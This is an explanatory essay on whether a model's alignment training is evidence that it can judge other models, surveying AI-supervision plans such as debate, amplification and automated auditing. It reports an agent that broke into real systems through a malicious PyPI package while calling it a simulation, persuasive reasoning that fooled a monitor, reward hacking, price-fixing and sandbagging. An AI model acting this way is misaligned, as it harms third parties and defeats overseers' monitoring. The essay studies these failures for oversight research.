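# Using a model's alignment training as evidence that it can judge alignment

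## The argument and the training it appeals to

In AI safety, people call a language model aligned when it behaves as its developers and users would want. Developers work towards this through alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour to fit what people approve of or a written set of principles. People often argue that a model trained on human preferences must have learned what people value, and that people can therefore trust it to judge whether other models are aligned. This is the argument from training, and it matters because models now produce far more text and logged activity than anyone can read, and developers are giving a growing share of the reading to other models.

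A 2026 case illustrates the practice. The developer Anthropic gave one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model opened an account at PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model generally called its activity a simulation. Anthropic later ran the record past a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, another of its models, to test whether the monitor would have raised an alarm. It flagged about 1% of the actions.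 When the investigators removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

So the monitor could find fault with the actions alone, but mostly stopped doing so once it also had the acting model's account of them. Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake in their first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They took the model's professed belief that it was in a simulation at face value, and later withdrew that reading. Simply hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't help either. In a related incident with an unreleased research model, the same monitor raised flags only because that model had noticed the harm it was doing and written it down.

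### Five steps

A careful defender could argue from training as follows. Prompts vary too much for a model to behave acceptably by rote, so a model that does must have some general picture of what people find acceptable. Judging another model's conduct draws on the same picture, and checking work is often easier than producing it. The defender could add that the fair comparison is with human reviewers, who are slow and also make mistakes. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, more than any human team could have read. Anthropic also admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed training tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic,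 gives the strongest version of this ambition, which is a model as good as people at alignment research "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well".

For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true of the judging model:

1. Learning: it learned what people value.
2. Recognition: it can spot departures from those values in another model's behaviour.
3. Honesty: it reports the departures it spots.
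4. Reach: the first three still hold for behaviour unlike anything in its training.
5. Independence: it does not share the errors of the model it judges.

Learning, recognition and honesty can each fail while the others hold. For example, a clinic might use one model to answer patients and manage files, and a second model to review the first one's records. Learning fails if the people who rated answers during training preferred a confident tone, so that the reviewer sincerely marks down every correct "I don't know". Recognition fails if the reviewer knows that patient data must stay inside the clinic but misses the one line in a long script that copies it out. Honesty fails if the reviewer catches that line but writes "no concerns" because the manager who asked for the review mentioned that the launch is tomorrow. This last failure is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want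 to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

Reach fails when the clinic moves from one assistant to forty agents, each doing a harmless-looking part of something no rater ever saw. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, raises a similar worry in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. He says good conduct in chatbot roles is "very little evidence" about models that are much more capable and work much more independently. Herd is talking about behaviour, but his point also applies to judgement.

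Independence is the least intuitive of the five, since a judge can lack it and still be accurate on average. Suppose the clinic's assistant goes wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer misjudges 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, about one case in 400 is both wrong and unnoticed. If they err on exactly the same cases, because both models learned from the same data, the figure is one in 20. A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this ability. Adding more judges with similar training does not restore independence. *EigenBench*, a method for measuring models' values, has a group of models score one another against a written set of principles and combines the scores into a weighted consensus. It uses no ground truth, meaning no correct verdicts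 established without relying on the judges, so a blind spot common to the whole group would pass into the consensus.

In the PyPI case, the step that failed was most likely recognition, because the monitor missed the harm when a persuasive story accompanied it. Learning probably did not fail, since the monitor flagged many of the bare actions, and nothing suggests that it saw the harm and kept quiet. But the monitor and the model it judged came from the same developer, and if both were inclined to accept "this is only a simulation", that would be a failure of independence. Testing a monitor built on another company's model on the same record would help distinguish the two explanations.

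### What the training feeds the model

The data used in alignment training is narrower than human preferences themselves, and it differs from stage to stage. The argument's phrase "trained on human preferences" is therefore imprecise.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. For its most recent models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. The model is trained to predict kind and cruel passages alike. It can learn a great deal this way about how people praise, blame and argue, so the claim that it knows something of human values is plausible even before alignment training begins. But learning to predict what people wrote doesn't show the model which of them to agree with.

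*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure for the next step, collecting comparisons. Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the workers use their own intuitions. They chose workers mostly by spot-checking their writing, on the conjecture that people who write well judge well, and did not try to filter them by the quality of their choices. Each comparison records which answer the worker picked, but not whether they picked it because it was true, because it sounded true, or because the other one was tedious to read.

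Developers then use these records to train a preference model, which learns to give higher scores to the answers workers chose. There is good evidence that preference models learn from these choices. On a separate set of test questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers, the preference models of Bai and colleagues did far better than ordinary language models, and the researchers concluded that the workers' data had taught "the desired lessons". What the models learned depended closely on the question workers were asked. In the same experiments, a preference model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. That makes sense, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is a harmful one. Training on both kinds of data fixed this. A forum post, *starting thoughts on rlhf*, raises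 the remaining doubt that the preference model may have learned "humans will approve of this" rather than the values behind the approval. Either would produce the same scores on ordinary cases.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are predictions of what human raters would prefer, and they can diverge from the raters' actual preferences. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparison data in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant using scores from the first model and tracked its scores from the second. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model rated the assistant higher than the second did, although both had learned from the same kind of choices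 by the same kind of people, so some of the later improvement was specific to the first model's scoring.

The problem persists in better models. In February 2026, Anthropic threw out three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept piling on disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted to check.

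Finally, developers can replace the human comparisons with an AI's. They write down principles, ask a model which of two answers fits them better, and use its verdicts in place of the crowd workers' choices. Tao and Li (2024) found that feedback even from a weak, cheap model could rival or exceed fully human-annotated data for alignment training. This supports AI judgement, at least on ordinary answers. But the training signal is now one model's interpretation of written principles, so "it was trained on human preferences" comes to mean, in part, that it learned from another model's judgement of what people would want. The argument from training therefore depends on someone having already trusted an AI judge.

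### Behaving, knowing and judging

An AI judge is a language model that someone asks to score or compare another model's behaviour. The prompt can be very brief. One prompt in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tells the judge that it is helping to assess a different model, shows it a question and an answer, and asks for a number from 0 to 100 for "how well aligned is the model's answer with human values", without defining human values. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gives scores on the same scale, and any answer below a threshold counts as misaligned. The judge has to rely on its own training for the missing definition, so using its scores already assumes that this training qualifies it to judge alignment. That assumption may do little harm when the misconduct is crude, such as praise for violence, but it matters more when the misconduct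 is subtle.

People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims: that a model behaves well, that it knows what good behaviour is, and that it judges others accurately. Alignment training aims most directly at behaviour. They assume that a model trained to behave well will also learn what good behaviour is, and that this knowledge will let it judge others accurately.

A model does not always act on what it knows. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical. In the PyPI incident, investigators measured this gap by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the record on its own and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the pieces, while the acting model had clearly said the evidence was real at about 1% of its actions.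 The comparison is slightly unfair because only the copies were asked directly, which might explain the 27% of actions where the acting model's reasoning did not address the question. In the other 72%, it concluded that the evidence was part of a simulation. These results both weaken and support the argument from training. The ability to recognise the facts does not guarantee good behaviour, but copies of a model that behaved badly recognised the facts rather well when asked to judge them.

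The best evidence that better-behaved models are also better judges comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), which ranked 15 models twice. The first ranking was by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline model's, and the second was by how well their verdicts on pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 on 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts and 0.84 on a more open-ended set (1 would mean an identical order).

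Those high correlations cover only the clearer cases, because the researchers first discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its mind when the two answers swapped places. This filter removed 51% of the technical cases and 58% of the open-ended ones, and the correlation was much lower without it. The study also defines "alignment" as giving helpful, high-quality answers in general, which is broader than refraining from misconduct. General ability could explain the whole pattern, since more capable models tend to be better at both writing and comparing answers. The best of the 15 judges may still be a poor judge in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a model rejects its own answer to a mathematics problem, as well as studies that find checking answers harder than producing them in some settings and easier in others.

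### What could test each step

Testing a judge requires ground truth. Experimenters can get it by planting a fault, but investigators of real incidents usually have to reconstruct it. Even when investigators are sure that a judge failed, they may not know which step failed unless they can vary the record, as Anthropic did when it removed the reasoning.

| Kind of evidence | Steps it can test | Main weakness |
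|---|---|---|
| Philosophical analysis of what training can show about a judge | All five, as conditions on the inference | Gives no error rates |
| Formal results on preference models, and benchmarks | Learning and recognition; reach, if the cases differ from the training data | The "right answer" is often another rater's verdict |
| Experiments on flattery and leniency | Honesty and independence | A shift in scores may be too small to change a decision |
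| Experiments that train models to cheat | Honesty and reach, and whether bad behaviour spoils judgement | Faults that researchers induce may differ from those that arise unprompted |
| Trials of models as supervisors, trainers or auditors | Recognition, honesty, reach and independence | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Real investigations | All five in combination | Ground truth is scarce, and the failing step is hard to isolate |

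## Plans for AI to supervise AI and what they assume about the supervisor

Researchers were already planning for AI to supervise AI in 2018, when language models were barely capable of it. In some plans models assist a human judge, and in others a model is the judge. Some researchers argue explicitly that a model's alignment training is evidence that it can judge alignment, while others rely on this argument without stating it. A few have looked for schemes that would work even if the supervising model had no good values.

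### A person judges, with models as assistants

Some model outputs are too large or too technical for anyone to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. If developers instead train a model heavily on a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

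Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, which splits hard questions into easier ones. A person thinks of a useful subquestion and asks the current model, repeats this a few times, and combines the replies into a final answer. The researchers then train the model to give that answer directly. At first the model replies at random, so the person is in effect working alone. Once the model can copy the person's simplest answers, the person can use it to help with slightly harder questions, and those answers become the next training data. The model, X, keeps learning to imitate Amplify(X), the person working with several copies of X, and Amplify(X) improves as X does. The copies needn't work together efficiently, as long as together they do a little better than one copy alone.

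A person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system can have copies of the model estimate building costs, forecast ridership, and look for risks. The person then decides how to weigh a lower cost against serving fewer neighbourhoods. The model has no outside measure of which design is better. That judgment comes only from the person's choices about how to combine these results, so nobody has to trust the model's values at this stage.

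A person can't answer an enormous number of questions, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's choices and use it to generate the training data. They also hope that the main model will learn the value judgements and eventually help weigh the considerations. As training goes on, the scheme therefore comes to depend on whether a model that copied a person's decisions has also learned the values behind them.

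Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether people can split up real tasks. A hand-written program stood in for the person, on five kinds of puzzle with definite answers, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned the puzzles with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to that program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Learning to split up a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than learning to solve it, but none of the puzzles involved judgments about values.

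*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a later variant in which a person also inspects the model whenever it changes, with help from that same model. This gives the person an assistant as capable as the model under inspection, but it gives up most of the independence, because a blind spot in the model would affect both its behaviour and its help with the inspection.

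Recursive reward modelling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), is a similar plan. It starts with an agent that learns from ordinary human feedback. Developers use the feedback to train a reward model, which is a preference model whose scores they then use to train the agent. That agent helps a person evaluate a second, more capable agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the second agent's task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, the first might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the person can grade the book without reading all of it.

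Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy", which is nearly identical to the learning step. They point out that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as the difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples. This makes the assumption a reasonable starting point, but the support is an analogy, and they admit that current methods do poorly outside their training data. They also assume that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it, which supports recognition. Yes-or-no questions are an exception because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, though the person can ask for an explanation and check that.

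Humans have to keep checking during training. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Fresh human feedback lets the reward model adapt as the agent finds loopholes. As the chain of agents grows, though, the person does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the details to trusted agents. Leike and colleagues list five ways to earn this trust: design choices, testing, studying a model's internal workings, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They therefore treat successful training on human feedback as something to confirm by other means.

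Leike and colleagues compare the chain of agents to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and every aligned agent helps to produce an aligned successor, then all of them are aligned. They call it "an important open question" whether small errors grow along the chain. As a rough illustration, if each link had an independent 5% chance of passing on a serious flaw, a chain of ten links would have about a 40% chance of containing one. They suggest using groups of agents, or agents that look for mistakes, to dampen the errors. But they also allow all the agents to be copies of one model, and copies are likely to overlook the same things. The person's checklist must also be complete, because nothing constrains how an agent handles an aspect of the task that nobody evaluates.

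### Two models argue in front of a person

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes another arrangement. Two models defend competing answers to a question, taking turns to make short arguments, and a person decides who won. Training rewards the winner, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes whether or not it cares about the truth. Debate is the clearest early attempt to avoid relying on a model's alignment training as evidence, at least as evidence of its honesty. It depends instead on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

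Leike and colleagues borrow an analogy from the debate paper to show what an opponent adds. With a single model, the person can solve problems of the form ∃x φ(x), meaning "there is a proposal x that passes the check φ". The model finds x and the person runs the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning "there is a proposal x that survives every objection y". The person couldn't check every possible objection, but the opponent only has to find one that works. Further rounds add replies and counter-replies, which in principle let the person settle much harder questions.

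The analogy assumes that the opponent will find a good objection if there is one. Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that this assumption failed when people played the debaters. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained an error neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. In terms of the formula, a winning y existed but nobody could find it. Irving says that there is still no good solution to these obfuscated arguments, and that amplification and Constitutional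 AI could face the same problem once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise.

What models learn from debate also depends on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what debate would need in order to reward the right behaviour: guarantees that training explores enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. A judge who prefers the wrong answer after hearing both sides will train the debaters to argue for it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a later version of debate at Anthropic, a human judge also decides the answer. If developers replace the human with an AI to save money, they again need some reason to trust the judge's values. Two debaters with the same training may also share a blind spot, in which case neither will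 raise the objection that matters.

### A model judges by written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaces many individual human judgments with a model's. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its picks are used as training feedback. In the 2022 version, these picks replaced human comparisons only for harmlessness, and human comparisons still taught the model to be helpful. People also wrote the principles and tested the finished assistant.

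The plan relies less on the argument from training than one might expect, because the AI judge in the original experiments was either a model fresh from pretraining or one trained on human feedback only to be helpful. Anthropic based its confidence in the judge on the model's general knowledge of what people consider harmful and on a test with a few hundred human-labeled comparisons. Large models did almost as well on this test as preference models trained on human choices, which is direct evidence that they can recognize the better answer in ordinary cases. Nobody tested whether the judge would do equally well on conduct that the people who wrote the comparisons had never imagined, so the plan assumes that its ability extends to such conduct.

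Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes the leading companies have been training models against models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. They show a model the result of a task and ask it to judge that result, which lets them train on tasks with no definite answer. Irving expects this to work for a while and eventually fail. He was guessing at his former employers' methods from outside, but the overall strategy he describes closely matches the argument from training. He thinks the companies want to make models "generally good in some way", so that the models supervise themselves well as they get stronger, and to use close monitoring to catch problems this misses.

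### Leike's automated alignment researcher

Jan Leike first argued for automating alignment research in 2022, while at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike argued that people don't have to solve alignment for every future system if they can build one system that makes progress on alignment faster than they can. Language models are a good starting point, in Leike's view, because they already have detailed knowledge of human preferences and values. The automated researcher would not have to be fully aligned, because people would evaluate its work and throw away anything they couldn't evaluate rigorously. "We have to mistrust what the model is doing anyway", Leike wrote. At this point, the plan relied on human checking for safety, and the model's training mainly made it useful.

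The plan therefore depends on evaluation being easier than generation. Leike's most interesting evidence is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee had accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would have agreed more than 60% of the time, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Still, the reviews clearly contained some signal, and they took about a hundredth of the effort of writing the papers.

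Leike also cited an experiment in which people with a model's help found 50% more flaws than people working alone. OpenAI compared how well a model could tell flawed answers from good ones with how well it could point out the flaws when asked. A large gap would suggest that the model could detect flaws it wasn't reporting, a failure of honesty. The gap was surprisingly small, though it did not shrink in larger models. Leike conceded that a hostile author could make evaluation much harder. For example, a malicious model could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer unfamiliar with this trick would see nothing wrong with the code.

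OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The team would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level. The team planned to use AI to help evaluate other AI, and to study whether models carry good behaviour over from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside models. To test its methods, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether the methods caught them. These models would supply ground truth for the recognition step. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

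By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike hoped for a model that people could trust more than themselves. The model's alignment was now supposed to justify relying on it, whereas in 2022 the human check had made up for doubts about the model. Leike bases the case for alignment mainly on automated auditing, not on training alone. An AI auditor looks for misbehaviour by putting the model in a tempting situation, and a separate AI judge scores what the model does. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Leike calls it the best measure available, "albeit very imperfect".

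This is somewhat circular, because the evidence that a model is aligned enough to trust comes largely from another model's verdicts, and people need a reason to trust that model too. For now they have a fairly good reason, since they can read the records and check the verdicts. Leike says that this is alignment "on easy mode", and that it will change when people can no longer follow what models do. Improving a model would then feel like optimising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

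Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on AI-assisted supervision to tasks that nobody can grade reliably, which he calls hard fuzzy tasks, and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so there was little for its methods to improve. He proposes working around the problem. Much alignment research has measurable results, and where it doesn't, researchers can write a scoring guide and keep refining it. They can also let models try many ideas, keep the interesting results, and have models replicate these several times. Replication guards against flukes but would be less effective against a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

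### Objections to automating the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of checking an automated researcher. People can examine its work, or they can examine the process that produced the work, for example by testing whether the model reasons well and honestly. Experimental work is easier to check directly than conceptual work, where experts disagree about what counts as progress. If people rely on the process instead, they need evidence of the model's honesty and judgement, and it becomes tempting to treat its alignment training as that evidence. Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful that people could automate experimental research first and use the results to make models more trustworthy before relying on them for conceptual work.

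Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton raise a different problem in *Automation collapse* (2024). If an AI designs a new safety method and people check it only by testing the finished system, their confidence comes entirely from the tests. They are in much the same position as if they had tried one method after another until something passed, and the designer's apparent intelligence adds no assurance. A theoretical argument that people can follow would help, because it would be a different kind of evidence. The objection is compatible with Leike's point that automation could produce better ideas faster, but someone would still have to show that those ideas are safe.

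The reader who warned Leike about correlated errors adds that difficult judgements come up throughout the work, so people can't just single out a few tasks to check. A model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and an error in any of them could bias the result. Checking them all would take more work than automation saves. The reader expects the problem to get worse as models move past human work. Models can now learn from plenty of human writing what a clear plot or a good explanation of a proof looks like. Later they will have less of it to learn from and will have to rely more on preference data, which is a much less reliable guide. Leike would presumably reply that this stage is some way off, and that decisions based on taste take up only a small part of alignment researchers' time today.

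Irving disagrees with the companies mainly about how far a model's good behaviour will carry over from its training. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about this in 2018 or 2019. As Irving recalls, Amodei thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the behaviour to persist. Irving expects an abrupt change when models pass human level, and all of today's data comes from before that point. As an example, he cites Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it still avoided them in factual answers but would write horribly racist poems.

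Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and the interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a more capable one would surely make the connection. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but thought it unwise to rely on that. He also pointed to Go, where a model that trains long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. If the AI judge stays at a fixed strength while the model it grades improves, the model could likewise learn tricks that work only on that judge. The companies' answer is to improve the judge along with the model. Irving said that if developers already had a perfect superintelligence, they could use it to supervise the training of every earlier model, and all would go well. In reality, earlier models have to supervise later ones, and nobody knows whether a slightly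 flawed supervisor moves its successors towards good behaviour or away from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, is more pessimistic still. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions, and anything much like them, cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They seem to be closer on present methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that none of the current ways of using models to help supervise themselves definitely works at scale, and that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed. But he thinks research might close the gap. Resolution is betting partly on mathematical theory, because a computer can check a proof, which makes theory safer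 to automate than research that needs a human opinion. It would still take judgement to decide whether the mathematics describes real models.

A pessimist can also object that the human raters may be biased. If they tend to prefer the more reassuring of two papers on AI risk, a model that learns from their grades will learn to reassure, and using it as a judge will only spread their mistake faster. A defender can reply that developers might train a model to imitate how careful people change their minds as evidence comes in, so that after enough work it holds better views than its raters began with. This improves on copying the raters' current opinions, but somebody still has to recognise careful reasoning on a subject where the raters have been rewarding the wrong conclusions.

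Even so, some people who helped design the earlier plans now also hope that AI will find the solution. In November 2026 Christiano discussed superintelligence with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out an answer while they rapidly improve one another.

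### Training overseers on questions with known answers

Another response is to train the supervisor on the job of supervising instead of relying on its values. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, which Jacob Steinhardt published in July 2026, describes how the research organisation Transluce hopes to do this. The supervisor would answer questions about one particular model, such as whether that model deliberately does worse on tests of its abilities (called sandbagging). Transluce wants to turn every such question into a short program that runs an experiment on the model and prints the result.

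To test for sandbagging, the program generates a batch of tasks and gives each one to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. An AI judge rates the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. Given a gap, the overseer has to predict what kind of tasks produced it, that is, to estimate P(kind of task | gap > 1.5). A good overseer could suggest where to look for sandbagging before anyone has run the experiment.

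Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs, mostly based on experiments in published papers, with about 10,000 different inputs for each, which would give the overseer roughly a billion records to learn from. Further training would reward it for solving harder tasks whose answers a program can verify, and a last stage would teach it to take questions in plain English. At the end, people can check the overseer's claim by running the code themselves.

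Steinhardt says that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because each record contains what the program really printed. This is a much firmer basis than a rater's opinion, and it means that most of what the overseer learns doesn't depend on the argument from training. But the printed result is only as meaningful as the program. In the sandbagging test, an ordinary language model rates skill. If that judge happens to favour long answers, and the safety label makes the model being tested more concise, the program will report sandbagging where there is none. Steinhardt describes such judges as a cheap stand-in for human judgement. They are easier to check than a judge asked how well aligned an answer is, because they answer narrow questions, but using them still requires some trust in an AI's judgement.

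Re-running the code will expose false reports of problems, but not problems that the overseer failed to mention, whether through ignorance or dishonesty, because nobody will know which program to run. Some of the most worrying questions, such as whether a model is cheating in a way that fools expert programmers, may also be hard to turn into a program whose output can be trusted.

| Plan | Role of the argument from training | Learning | Recognition | Honesty | Reach | Independence |
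|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Silent at first, larger as models take over the person's part | Model copies a person's decisions | Person splits the question into easy parts | Assumed | Hard questions must reduce to easier ones | Weak, since the helpers are copies of one model |
| Recursive reward modelling | Learning assumed openly, with other evidence required for trust | Stated as an assumption | Rests on judging being easier than doing | Assumed of the helper | Each agent helps with a harder task than its own | Uncertain, and errors may accumulate |
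| Debate | Built to avoid it | Left to the human judge | Opponent looks for flaws | Comes from rivalry | Fails if neither side can find the flaw | Weak if both debaters share a blind spot |
| Constitutional AI | Mostly silent | General knowledge plus written principles | Tested against human choices | Assumed | Assumed beyond the test cases | Weak if a model judges its own relatives |
| Automated alignment researcher | Small in 2022, central by 2026 | Inferred from audits by other models | People read the work while they can follow it | Inferred from the same audits | Unsolved where nobody can grade the work | Weak if one model does most of the research |
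| Transluce's overseer | Mostly avoided, but returns through AI judges inside the programs | People decide what to test for | Trained on experiments with known results | People re-run the code, which misses omissions | Depends on the range of experiments | Better where results don't depend on an AI judge |

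## Whether a judge's training can count as evidence for its judgement

The argument from training is that a judge's views are right because of how the judge acquired them. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a large literature on such inferences, mostly about people. Philosophers have asked when the history of a belief counts for or against it, and whether a source of belief can provide evidence of its own reliability.

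### What a belief's history can show

It is usually a mistake to reject a claim because of where it came from. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease. Even if that were true, a critic would still have to answer Marx's reasons. But history does sometimes matter. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief is unjustified, because the coin has no connection to the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track" and gives debunking arguments a general form:

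1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is off track, meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified.

The conclusion leaves open whether p is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who finds out that they took the pill should stop relying on the belief, though it could still be true by luck. (One species is in fact native there.)

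The causal premise of a debunking argument requires more than showing that an off-track process influenced a belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Kahane explains that the off-track process must leave no room for anything that does track the truth. A useful test is whether the person would have held the belief even if it were false. In Kahane's example, a doting mother admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much, so her admiration isn't evidence about him.

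The way a belief was formed can be a reason to trust it. If a pupil learned arithmetic from a teacher who marked only correct answers as correct, we have good reason to trust the pupil's sums. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* applies the same reasoning to ethics. If people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they have recognised good reasons for them, a causal explanation that leaves out this recognition is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs.

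Training on approval resembles the arithmetic class in some cases and the pill in others. Suppose a rater compares two answers about the safe dose of a medicine, looks the dose up, and picks the correct one. If the correct dose had been different, the rater would have picked the other answer, and training would have pushed the model toward that answer instead. Now suppose the rater compares two long scripts, one of which leaks private data in a line the rater never reads. The rater picks the script with the clearer explanation, and would have picked it whether or not it contained the leak. This comparison can't teach the model that leaks are bad, and it may teach the model that a clear explanation excuses them.

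Training on approval tracks a feature of behaviour to the extent that changing the feature would have changed the raters' choices. A model's training is therefore some evidence that it can judge the kinds of conduct its raters could see and understood. It is much weaker evidence that the model can judge conduct its raters would have missed, which is the conduct developers most want an AI judge to catch.

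A defender can reply that models don't learn only from approval. During pretraining, a model also reads security manuals and court judgments, often written by people who knew exactly why a leak was harmful. The debunker's causal premise fails for anything the model learned that way. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the evidence for the judge is now that it read a great deal of competent writing, and its training on human preferences adds little.

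The strength of a debunking argument therefore depends on the details of how the judgements arose. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues this about ethics, against philosophers who treat the evolutionary facts as largely irrelevant. Those facts are hard to recover, and Kahane describes some of the historical explanations in use as sketchy speculation. Developers are better placed because they have the comparisons their raters made. They could sample these and check how often the raters could have noticed a given fault.

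### If the raters' own values are off track

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the raters too. Natural selection shaped human values, and it favoured whatever helped people reproduce, which may have little to do with what is good. If so, the raters' approval could be a poor guide to what is good even when they see everything. They acknowledge that such arguments are extremely controversial. Kahane thinks that if these arguments work at all, they undermine far more of our values than the people who use them usually intend.

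Most of an AI judge's present work doesn't depend on solving this problem. To decide whether a model leaked data or lied about its test results, the judge needs to know what people object to, but not whether they are right to object. The problem would become serious if people asked models to settle questions on which human values may themselves be biased. Dale and Saad give the example of how much the preferences of digital minds should count.

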